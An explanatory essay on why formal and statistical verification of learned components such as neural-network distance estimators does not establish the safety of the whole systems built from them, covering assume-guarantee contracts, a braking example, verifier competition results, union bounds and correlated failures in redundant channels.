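# Why verifying learned components does not verify the systems built from them

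## How engineers reason from parts to whole

Engineers cannot test an aircraft, a railway signalling system or a car in every situation it will meet, so they check its parts and then reason from the parts to the whole. This checking is called verification and validation (V&V). Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it must do, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The system is the complete machine operating in its surroundings, and a component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a sensor, a brake or the program that decides when to brake.

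Some of these parts are now learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of specifying it by hand. A typical example is a neural network that estimates distance from camera images. Its developers collect images together with the correct distances, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs are close to the correct ones. When a system contains learned components, the argument from parts to whole often fails. An engineer can check every component with the best available methods and still lack good grounds for calling the system safe. This claim applies only to current methods, and in some restricted settings researchers have managed to verify systems with learned components from their parts.

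### Where the claim comes from

Most published versions of the claim are more cautious than that, and several are requests for research. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, reported on three workshops about autonomous systems. They thought it might be possible to verify a control module formally, by proving mathematically that it meets its specification, but that verification of neural-network perception modules "would necessarily be statistical". They urged researchers to invest in methods for combining these module-level guarantees into end-to-end ones. This implies that such methods were lacking, but Topcu and colleagues did not argue that they were or explain why.

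In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) asked how a verified property of one component would "lift" to the whole AI system, and which properties are local and which are global and so cannot be handled piece by piece. Wing thought that decades of work on conventional systems gave a good starting point for answering these questions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) leaves open the similar question of how low-level evidence might support a statement such as "the system will operate correctly for the next 100 days with probability above 99%".

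In an appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) judged formal verification techniques for machine learning to be in their infancy. They gave three reasons. A model may behave differently in the field than it did under test, which makes it hard to state formal claims about it; some of its building blocks may resist mathematical modelling; and real models are usually too big for existing tools. All three concern the learned model alone. The appendix is therefore good evidence that verifying a component is hard, but it has no bearing on what engineers could conclude about the whole system once the component was verified.

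In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) observed that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems, but that "we do not as yet have such theories for AI-based systems". Researchers have since proposed partial theories, some of which apply contracts to neural networks.

The most recent of these documents, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), comes from a committee convened to set a research agenda. The committee called determining whether a mixed collection of components makes a safe whole a major aspect of V&V, and criticized machine learning research for looking almost entirely at components in isolation. The best image classifier it cited misclassifies 3.0% of the images in a standard benchmark, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate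 of 10⁻⁹. The committee wanted safety engineers to design systems that reach a failure rate their learned components cannot reach, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) for when the camera fails.

### Why engineers check parts separately

The main reason to check parts separately is that a system can have far more states than its components have in total. A component's state is its complete condition at one moment, and a system's state combines the states of all its components. If one component has Q₁ possible states and another has Q₂, the pair has up to Q₁ × Q₂. Ten components with 100 states each have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. A computer examining a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Checking each component separately would require examining only 1,000 states in total.

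Many joint states can never occur, but too many remain for model checking, an automatic technique that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) points out that a model checker has to store the explored states in memory, which is impossible for most realistic systems. This is usually called the state explosion problem. Quantities such as speed and distance make it worse because they vary continuously, which gives even a single component infinitely many states.

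Engineers also divide the work for more mundane reasons. One firm supplies the radar, another the brakes, and neither may be willing to show the other its designs. The parts also call for different mathematics, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives as a reason for doing so, since a proof technique that suits a controller may be useless for a neural network. Safety engineers already divide risk among the parts. According to the National Academies committee, they decide how much risk is tolerable for the system, allocate targets to subsystems and components, and then design each part to meet its target.

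Compositional reasoning derives a property of the whole system, such as "the car never hits the obstacle ahead", from properties of its components, such as "the brakes respond within 0.1 s", and from how the components connect.

This step was not routine even before neural networks. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, argued that researchers had not achieved automated compositional verification for conventional systems, and that the rigorous methods that safety standards require were affordable only for small systems, of perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Conventional engineering offers a form of argument that is sound when its conditions hold, and long experience of making those conditions hold in particular cases. Learned components should be measured against that standard.

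### The assume-guarantee rule

Few components behave well in every setting. A braking controller that receives random numbers instead of distances will crash the car, and no one would call that a defect in the controller. So engineers attach a contract to each component, which specifies what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

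Cobleigh and colleagues write a contract as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is the component, A is the assumption and P is the property. The formula is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. A trace is the sequence of states that a system and its environment pass through in one run. A system satisfies P if P permits every trace the system can produce, so a single forbidden trace, however rare, means the system does not satisfy P.

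The basic rule for two components is then:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Under this rule, if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The word "true" marks an empty assumption, and ∥ means that the two components run side by side. The rule works because M₂ is part of the combined system, so A holds on every trace of that system. The contract of M₁ therefore applies, and P holds too. The engineer can establish P by checking the two components separately, without building their joint state space.

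Somebody must still find A. If the assumption is too weak, M₁ can violate P even when the assumption holds. If it is too strong, M₂ does not satisfy it. Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search for one class of systems. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption, a model checker tries it on M₁ and then on M₂, and each counterexample shows whether to tighten or loosen the assumption. The procedure always ends with a verdict, and they applied it to the Executive module of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. It works because both components are finite-state models that a machine can search exhaustively.

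The rule also allows dependence in only one direction. M₂ has to ensure A without any help from M₁, whereas real components often depend on each other. Suppose that the camera gives accurate distances as long as the car brakes smoothly, because hard braking pitches the camera forward, and that the controller brakes smoothly as long as the distances are accurate. These contracts don't guarantee accurate distances or smooth braking, because both can fail together. Each component's assumption would then be false, so neither would have broken its contract even though the car would be in danger.

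A circular version of the rule therefore needs an extra argument over time. The engineer divides a run into steps and shows that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component keeps its guarantee at the next step if the other has kept its own up to now. If a guarantee ever failed, there would be a first step at which this happened. But both guarantees would have held until then, so neither component could have failed at that step. This is ordinary mathematical induction. It works for properties that are violated at a definite moment, such as the absence of collisions. It does not carry over directly to a guarantee that something good will eventually happen, because no single step violates such a guarantee.

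### A car braking for a stationary obstacle

A simplified emergency brake shows how the rule works. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and a sensor estimates the distance between them. When the estimate falls to 30 m, a controller applies the brakes fully until the car stops.

The brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which here is 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 m. Up to 0.1 s passes between the estimate reaching 30 m and the car beginning to slow, and in that time the car covers up to 2 m more. It therefore needs at most 27 m, so the 30 m threshold leaves at least 3 m to spare.

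Those 3 m are the whole allowance for errors in the distance estimate. If the estimate is 3 m too high, the reading reaches 30 m when the obstacle is really 27 m away, and the car stops just short of it. If the estimate is 5 m too high, the controller acts at 25 m, the brakes bite at 23 m, and the car strikes the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s, or 20 km/h. An estimate that is too low merely makes the car brake early, which may annoy the passengers or endanger the car behind but does not violate the property in question. The 30 m threshold is therefore safe only if the distance estimate is never more than 3 m too high. (Strictly, an overestimate does no harm while the obstacle is still 200 m off, so long as the reading has come down to 30 m by the time the true distance is 27 m. The plain 3 m bound asks for slightly more than that and is much easier to handle.)

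In the rule, M₁ is the controller with the brakes, P is "the car never hits the obstacle ahead", A is "the distance estimate is never more than 3 m too high", and M₂ is the sensor. The arithmetic above proves ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, but only for the assumed speed and road. At 25 m/s the car needs 39 m to stop, before any delay. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m from the original speed. In both cases it hits the obstacle even with a perfect sensor. Wing makes this dependence explicit by writing E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies P in the environment E. For example, M might be a self-driving car and E the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it. For the braking system, E includes a speed of at most 20 m/s and a dry road. Such conditions make up the operational domain, the range of road types, weather and speeds in which the designers intend the system to work.

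The remaining component is the sensor, which we first assume is a radar. A radar calculates distance from the time a radio wave takes to reach an object and return, so an error of 3 m corresponds to a timing error of 20 nanoseconds. The designer can trace such errors to causes such as the clock, electronic noise and stray reflections, quantify each one, and measure them on a test range. Radars do fail, sometimes by picking up the wrong object, but the designer knows from the physics where to look and can put what remains into the contract as an assumption about the surroundings.

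If a camera and a neural network replace the radar, the controller does not change, and the calculation that proved its contract still holds. The entire argument then depends on the network's 3 m bound, which raises the question of who could establish that bound.

Suppose that the network's worst overestimate was 2.4 m when its developers tested it on 100,000 images. The contract covers every image that the camera might deliver in the operational domain, and the error on an untested image could be much larger. For example, if the network misses the obstacle and reports the distance to a wall far behind it, the error could be 50 m. The braking engineers know how much error they can tolerate, but they cannot determine from their own work whether the network stays within that limit.

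To prove the bound, a specialist in formal verification would first need a precise description of the images it covers. Such a description is easy to give in a conventional proof, where the property holds for, say, every integer x or every sequence of steps the program can take. Nobody has a mathematical description of "every image of a stationary obstacle on a dry road". The National Academies committee raised the same difficulty when it asked how one would specify that there is a car in an image. Wing suggests describing the unseen data as a class of probability distributions, but warns that this description may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model, in which case the proof would miss the same cases as the model. Wing proposes checking the description by independent statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for people to inspect and refining it step by step.

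The engineers could also raise the threshold to 40 m, which would tolerate an overestimate of up to 13 m but make the system brake earlier and probably more often when it doesn't need to. This makes the bound easier to meet and may be sensible, but there would still be no one who could vouch that the overestimate stays within 13 m.

Seshia and colleagues make a more radical proposal, that engineers stop trying to specify the learned component. It is straightforward, they argue, to require that a vehicle keep a minimum distance from other objects, without referring to any part that uses machine learning. In their view, engineers should make this system-level requirement precise and settle for a "likely" specification of the component, good enough to guide testing. They are surely right that P is far easier to write down than an account of what it is to see an obstacle correctly. But engineers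 cannot apply the assume-guarantee rule to a component that has no contract. Without A, they have to analyse the whole system at once, which compositional reasoning was supposed to avoid.

### What the inference needs

For the radar, the argument from parts to whole depends on three conditions. Each part must have a specification and meet it. The other parts and the environment must satisfy the assumptions in each part's contract. The evidence that these two conditions hold must stay valid as long as the car is on the road.

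The condition on specifications is harder to meet for learned components than for conventional software, even though conventional software often lacks a written specification too. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) illustrates the difference with a program that computes taxes. Its components work out income, work out deductions and print a report, and each output is either right or wrong. Even if no one has written the specification down, the programmers could in principle supply it on demand and use it to decide which component is at fault for a wrong total. For a learned component, according to the National Academies committee, the specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete. The distance network is a slightly different case, because "never more than 3 m too high" is clear once someone has settled which images it covers. But engineers may never obtain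 a component that meets such a requirement perfectly, even if they can state it formally. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) describes this problem for object recognition and calls for tools that carry the uncertainty through the compositional argument, in place of contracts that a component either fulfils or breaks.

The condition on assumptions explains how a system can fail while a verified component behaves exactly as its designers proved it would. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), a workshop report from the US government's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program, notes that errors in perception can cause an otherwise intact decision-making component to behave incorrectly. In the braking example, the controller receives a reading of 35 m and correctly does not brake, but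 the car is already too close to stop. The failure comes from a mismatch between one component's guarantee and another's assumption, so an engineer who examines either component alone will not find it.

Finally, evidence has to stay valid after engineers gather it. Sifakis describes how aviation authorities ensure this by certifying an aircraft as a product that nobody may modify, including its hardware, so manufacturers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. Topcu and colleagues doubted that this could work for autonomous systems, because assumptions about the system and its environment change while the system runs. They proposed instead to "continually re-validate the assumptions" after a provisional verification. For the car, that would mean testing the 3 m bound again whenever the developers retrain the distance network, since the old results describe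 a network the car no longer uses.

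## What can be proved about a neural network and what the system needs

The braking argument now depends on a single statement, that the distance network's estimate is never more than 3 m too high. Programs called neural network verifiers can prove statements about trained networks, and they have improved quickly. But they usually prove different statements from the one the braking engineers need.

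### The missing specification

A verifier checks a network against a specification, but most learned components have only their training examples to serve as one, and those give the right answer only for the inputs they include.

To write the rule for "pedestrian" directly, an engineer would need a formula over the pixel values of an image. A colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. A pedestrian can stand anywhere in the picture, wear any colour and be half hidden behind a van. When a cloud covers the sun, nearly all the numbers change even though the pedestrian is still there. A formula that worked in all these cases would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the engineer would not need the network.

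The specification is therefore missing for the same reason that engineers use learning, which is that nobody can program the function by hand. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give this as one motive for machine learning in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They think that conventional software can reach ultra-high reliability because specifications are available, and that learned models are unlikely to reach it because specifications are not available for learned models.

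Engineers can still write down weaker properties. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, lists those that researchers have used. One is monotonicity, which requires, for example, that the network not favour the lower-earning of two loan applicants who differ only in income. Another is invariance, which requires, for example, that moving or resizing a car in a picture not change whether the network detects the car. Much of the research, though, concerns a property called local robustness.

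### Local robustness and how a verifier proves it

A network f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input close to x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for the distance between two images, usually measured as the largest change in any single pixel value. With ε = 2/255, every value in the image may change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, "the same answer" becomes "an answer within a set tolerance". Researchers became interested in this property after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

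Testing cannot establish local robustness. If each of 1.8 million values may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3 to the power of 1.8 million images to try. A verifier has to reason about all of them at once, and a toy network with two neurons is enough to show how. It estimates a distance in metres from a single brightness value x:

a = max(0, x − 3)

b = max(0, 3 − x)

distance = 20 + 2a + 2b

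Each neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. At x = 3, both neurons output 0 and the estimate is 20 m. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the estimate is at most 23 m for every x between 2 and 4.

The method that needs the least computation is to bound each layer in turn. If x is between 2 and 4, then x − 3 is between −1 and 1, so a is between 0 and 1. The same holds for b. The estimate is therefore between 20 m and 20 + 2 + 2 = 24 m. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows a and b to both be 1, which is impossible because a is positive only when x is above 3 and b only when x is below 3.

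The verifier can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 3, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the estimate is at most 22 m. If x is at most 3, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the estimate is again at most 22 m. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds. But each neuron that might or might not be active can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

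Better bounds make many of these splits unnecessary. Between x = 2 and x = 4, a is never more than (x − 2)/2 and b is never more than (4 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels out and a + b is at most 1, which gives 22 m without splitting. Leading verifiers pass such bounds through the whole network and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

### What verifiers can handle

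Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had reported on eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of instances, and an instance is a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or fail to decide. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. Its results on five benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

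| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label when between one and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same label when all pixels change slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
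| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label at ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label when pixels change by up to 1–15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The result for VGG-16 is an advance. The National Academies committee, writing about the 2023 competition, judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and named VGG-16 as a network that would need more memory-efficient tools. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had excluded easy instances, while some of the VGG-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change. Bensalem and colleagues had noted this trade-off, in which some methods limit the number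 of neurons and others limit how many inputs may vary.

Training a network to be provably robust also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report the standard and certified accuracy of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the ε-neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, one classifier had a standard accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the same design had 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of these pictures right. An engineer who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a network that makes more mistakes.

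Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, returned at least one wrong verdict or unusable counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no recorded errors. Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the organizers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. The proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof among them. The organizers would like tools to eventually output proofs that others can check.

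No verifier is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows such a method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". A benchmark in the 2026 competition translates 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks, so that the network has a counterexample exactly when the conditions can all be true at once. Four tools nevertheless decided all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the networks engineers care about may be easier.

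Some researchers went further and concluded that the worst case must take exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI released a machine-checked proof in October 2026 that the conjecture is false, so arguments that rest on it no longer work. The NP-completeness result does not depend on the conjecture, so it still holds.

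### Why robustness does not give the 3 m bound

Suppose a verifier proves the distance network robust around each of 1,000 test images, meaning that no change of up to two brightness steps per pixel moves the estimate by more than 0.1 m. If the worst overestimate on the test images was 2.4 m, the overestimate is at most 2.5 m on every image within that range of a test image. This guarantee covers a vast number of images but implies nothing about images outside that range.

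Almost every image from a moving car will be outside the regions these proofs cover. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests classifiers against movements of an indoor camera, with shifts of about 0.00001 m in either direction. A car at 20 m/s travels that far in half a microsecond. Each proof would cover about 0.00002 m of the car's path, so engineers would need about 50,000 of them for one metre of its approach to one obstacle in one kind of light, and a new set for the next obstacle.

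A network can also be robustly wrong. If it reports 50 m for an obstacle 30 m away, and does the same for every similar image, it is robust at that point even though the car could crash. Robustness is defined by comparing the network's answers with each other, not with the true distance. For a labelled test image, the verifier can require the correct answer throughout the neighbourhood, which rules out this failure there, but no one has labels for the images the car will meet on the road.

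Robustness is sometimes the wrong property to require. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by only a few brightness steps, so the image with the pedestrian can lie within ε of the image of the empty road. A network that is robust around these images gives both the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

To state the 3 m bound itself, someone has to connect images with true distances. Seshia and colleagues suggest describing a scene s by meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and treating the image as the output of a rendering procedure R. They use this to define semantic robustness, which requires similar scenes to produce similar outputs. With such a procedure an engineer could go further and write:

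for every scene s in the operational domain, f(R(s)) ≤ distance(s) + 3.

This is the guarantee the controller needs, and one of the competition's benchmarks comes close to it. One network generates a small picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for variations in the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one large network and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the input distance. The two best tools each decided 20 of the 21 instances, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

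Each of those instances covers only a small range of the five numbers. More seriously, the proofs apply only to pictures that the generator can produce. They carry over to a real camera only if the generator can produce every image the camera might capture, and no verifier can check that. The National Academies committee still thought the approach was promising for changes such as weather, which often can't be described by simple alterations of pixels. It expected meaningful results under specific assumptions about the environment, which seems about right.

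### Networks that engineers can verify together with the physics

Verification works much better when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft, and each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motions of the two aircraft. Engineers can write useful rules about these inputs, such as that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The rule applies to whole ranges of the five inputs, so a proof covers every encounter in those ranges, including those nobody has tested. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu verification problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

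Proving a rule about one piece of advice does not prove that the aircraft will not collide, because that depends on a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the network makes the next one. A separate competition deals with such closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. In each benchmark, a neural network controls a physical system with known equations of motion.

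The tools start with the set of all initial states the engineer wants to cover and bound the commands the network could give in them. They then use the equations of motion to bound the states the system could reach before the next command, and repeat the procedure from those states. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every initial state in the starting set for the period covered. But each step loosens the bounds, so after many steps the sets may be too large for the tools to prove anything.

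One of the benchmarks is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car travels at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The tool must prove that for the next 5 s the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 s, or roughly 52 m at the starting speed. The network produces a new output every 0.1 s, so the proof has to cover 50 outputs in a row.

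Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks to tell a pilot whether to climb or descend. A verification tool must account for both the networks' advice and the pilot's choice among several accelerations. Progress on such problems has been steady, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to ten times on some benchmarks.

Engineers can sometimes prove a system safe without following it step by step. In one benchmark included by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier has to show that a set of states contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves the set once inside. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely, by induction. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and found counterexamples for the other six. The systems had two to six state variables.

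In another benchmark, the same tool settled 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone under a neural controller, 68 of them with a proof. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. A proof about the approximation applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

These proofs cover whole systems with learned components, but they assume that the controller receives the true state. In the set-up that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the network's input is the actual state of the physical system, such as the real gap to the car in front. A real car has to measure that gap, and if it does so with a camera and a second network, the engineers again need a bound on the second network's error.

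### Working back from the system's requirement

In 2017 Seshia and colleagues had proposed that engineers specify the whole system precisely and do without an exact specification of the learned component. Their later work on formal specification adds a way to work back from the system to the network. They write the requirement for an emergency brake as a formula:

G [car moving ⇒ distance to object > Δ]

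G means "at every moment", so the formula requires the car to stay more than Δ away from any object whenever it is moving. They use a formula like this, together with a model of the rest of the system, to work out which of the network's inputs deserve attention.

Seshia and colleagues observe that not all misclassifications matter equally. For the braking car, only large overestimates of the distance to obstacles around 27 to 30 m away can cause a collision. Engineers could search for those errors, which is a much better use of effort than searching for any pixel change that alters any output.

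But they concede that the derived constraints are "guidance on where to search for counterexamples rather than a specification". Knowing that obstacles at 27 m matter is not enough to identify the arrays of pixels that show one, so a verifier still has no precise set of images to cover. A search, for instance in a simulator, may find failures but cannot show that there are none. The derived requirement is also specific to one design, and changes whenever the engineers move the braking threshold, even though the network and the road stay the same.

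Working backwards tells engineers what they must assume about a network, even if they cannot prove it. Published safety proofs seldom state such assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on controlling, verifying and monitoring systems that combine computers with physical machinery. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by its subject, often with several labels. About 54% of the labels for assumptions concerned the mathematical model of the system, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception and less than 6% concerned the behaviour of neural networks.

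Some of this is to be expected, since a paper about a conventional controller has no reason to mention neural networks. But Li and colleagues found that even when a system did contain a network, most guarantees treated it as part of the general model, for example as a smooth function. The few explicit assumptions usually concerned the training method or limited how fast the output can change with the input. An estimate can satisfy such a limit and still be 20 m too high, which is also the weakness of local robustness. Assumptions about perception were less common in safety guarantees than in performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle can clearly make a vehicle unsafe. Li and colleagues conclude that when one of these guarantees fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible, or whether anyone had examined its properties.

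## Combining failure rates

Nobody can yet prove the 3 m bound for real camera images, so the evidence for it will be statistical. Engineers might report that the distance network satisfied its contract in 99% of test runs. The assume-guarantee rule cannot use this figure, because it requires the assumption to hold on every trace. Engineers need a different rule for components that sometimes violate their contracts.

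### The union bound

Suppose that the network keeps its contract in 99% of runs, and that the controller and brakes keep theirs in 99%. In 100 typical runs, the network fails once and the brakes fail once. At most two of the runs contain a failure, so both parts keep their contracts in at least 98%. For probabilities p₁ and p₂, the calculation is:

P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

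This is the union bound, which *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses to combine contracts. It holds whether or not the failures are independent, so engineers can apply it without knowing how the two parts' failures are related.

With more parts, the engineer subtracts each part's failure probability from 1. For a hundred parts at 99% each, this gives a lower bound of zero on the probability that all of them keep their contracts. The real probability may be much higher. It would be about 37% if the failures were independent, and 99% if the parts only ever failed together. The parts' individual rates are consistent with all three results. To guarantee 99% for the whole system, each of the hundred parts would need 99.99%.

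The bound can also be too pessimistic because a broken contract does not always cause an accident. For example, an overestimate is harmless while the obstacle is far away. But the contracts don't specify what happens after a violation, so a bound based only on contracts has to include every such run as a possible crash.

Both probabilities must also describe the same distribution of traces, meaning the same mix of roads, weather and traffic. If the supplier measured the brakes on a dry test track and the developers measured the network on photographs of city streets, the two figures cannot be combined into a probability for a wet motorway. Testing both parts on the routes the car will drive would help, although the car's own actions also affect what its camera sees.

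### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies committee gives figures of 3% for the image classifier's error rate and 10⁻⁹ for a safety-critical system, but the two have different units. The first is the number of wrong labels per image, whereas safety targets usually limit failures per hour or per mission. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the usual requirement as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

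They also show how to convert a failure probability per run into a failure rate per hour. If a program runs K times an hour and fails with probability p each time, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or roughly Kpt when Kpt is small. A camera that takes ten images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, and a network with a 3% error rate would get about 1,080 of them wrong. If a single error could cause a crash, the network would need an error rate below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The gap would then be more than 30,000 times wider than the committee's figures suggest.

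Most misclassified images are harmless. Some of the classifier's errors are confusions between breeds of dog, which do not affect braking. An isolated error lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m, and engineers can allow for that by making the car brake slightly earlier. The danger comes from several errors in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million. But consecutive images show the same obstacle in the same light, so a network that misses the obstacle once will probably miss it again. The failure rate per hour therefore depends on how errors cluster, which the error rate per image does not measure.

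### What redundancy can and cannot do

How much a car gains from extra sensors depends on whether they fail at the same moments as the camera. A car might have six channels for detecting obstacles and brake if any one of them reports one. If each channel misses 3% of obstacles and the misses are independent, all six miss the same obstacle with probability 0.03⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than once in a billion cases.

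If 1% of the first channel's misses have a cause that affects all six channels, such as mud over every sensor, the probability that all six fail together is at least 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000. This minimum is about 400,000 times the figure for independent channels, and a seventh channel with the same weakness would not reduce it. Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each channel wrongly reports an obstacle in 3% of cases, the car could have false alarms in up to 18% of cases, by the union bound.

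For two channels there is an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to language models that check each other's answers. If the channels have error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint error rate when errors are independent (ρ = 0). Two channels with 3% error would both be wrong in 0.09% of cases if independent, but in 0.96% if ρ were 0.3. Correlation has a larger relative effect when the channels are more reliable. At an error rate of one in a million, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint errors 10,000 times more frequent. Without knowing ρ, an engineer can say only that the joint rate is no higher than the lower of the two error rates. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, error rates of 10% and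 5% give a joint rate of 0.5% if the errors are independent, but the joint rate could be as high as 5% if they are not.

Systems that take a majority vote face a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose errors depend partly on a shared factor, which one can think of as the question's difficulty. On the hardest questions, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding models makes a wrong majority more likely. If each model is 97% accurate and the shared factor produces an underlying correlation of 0.3, the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 even with an unlimited number of models.

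### Shared failures in separately written programs

Long before neural networks became common, software engineers hoped redundancy would make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

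Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the expected number if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher cannot explain them. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

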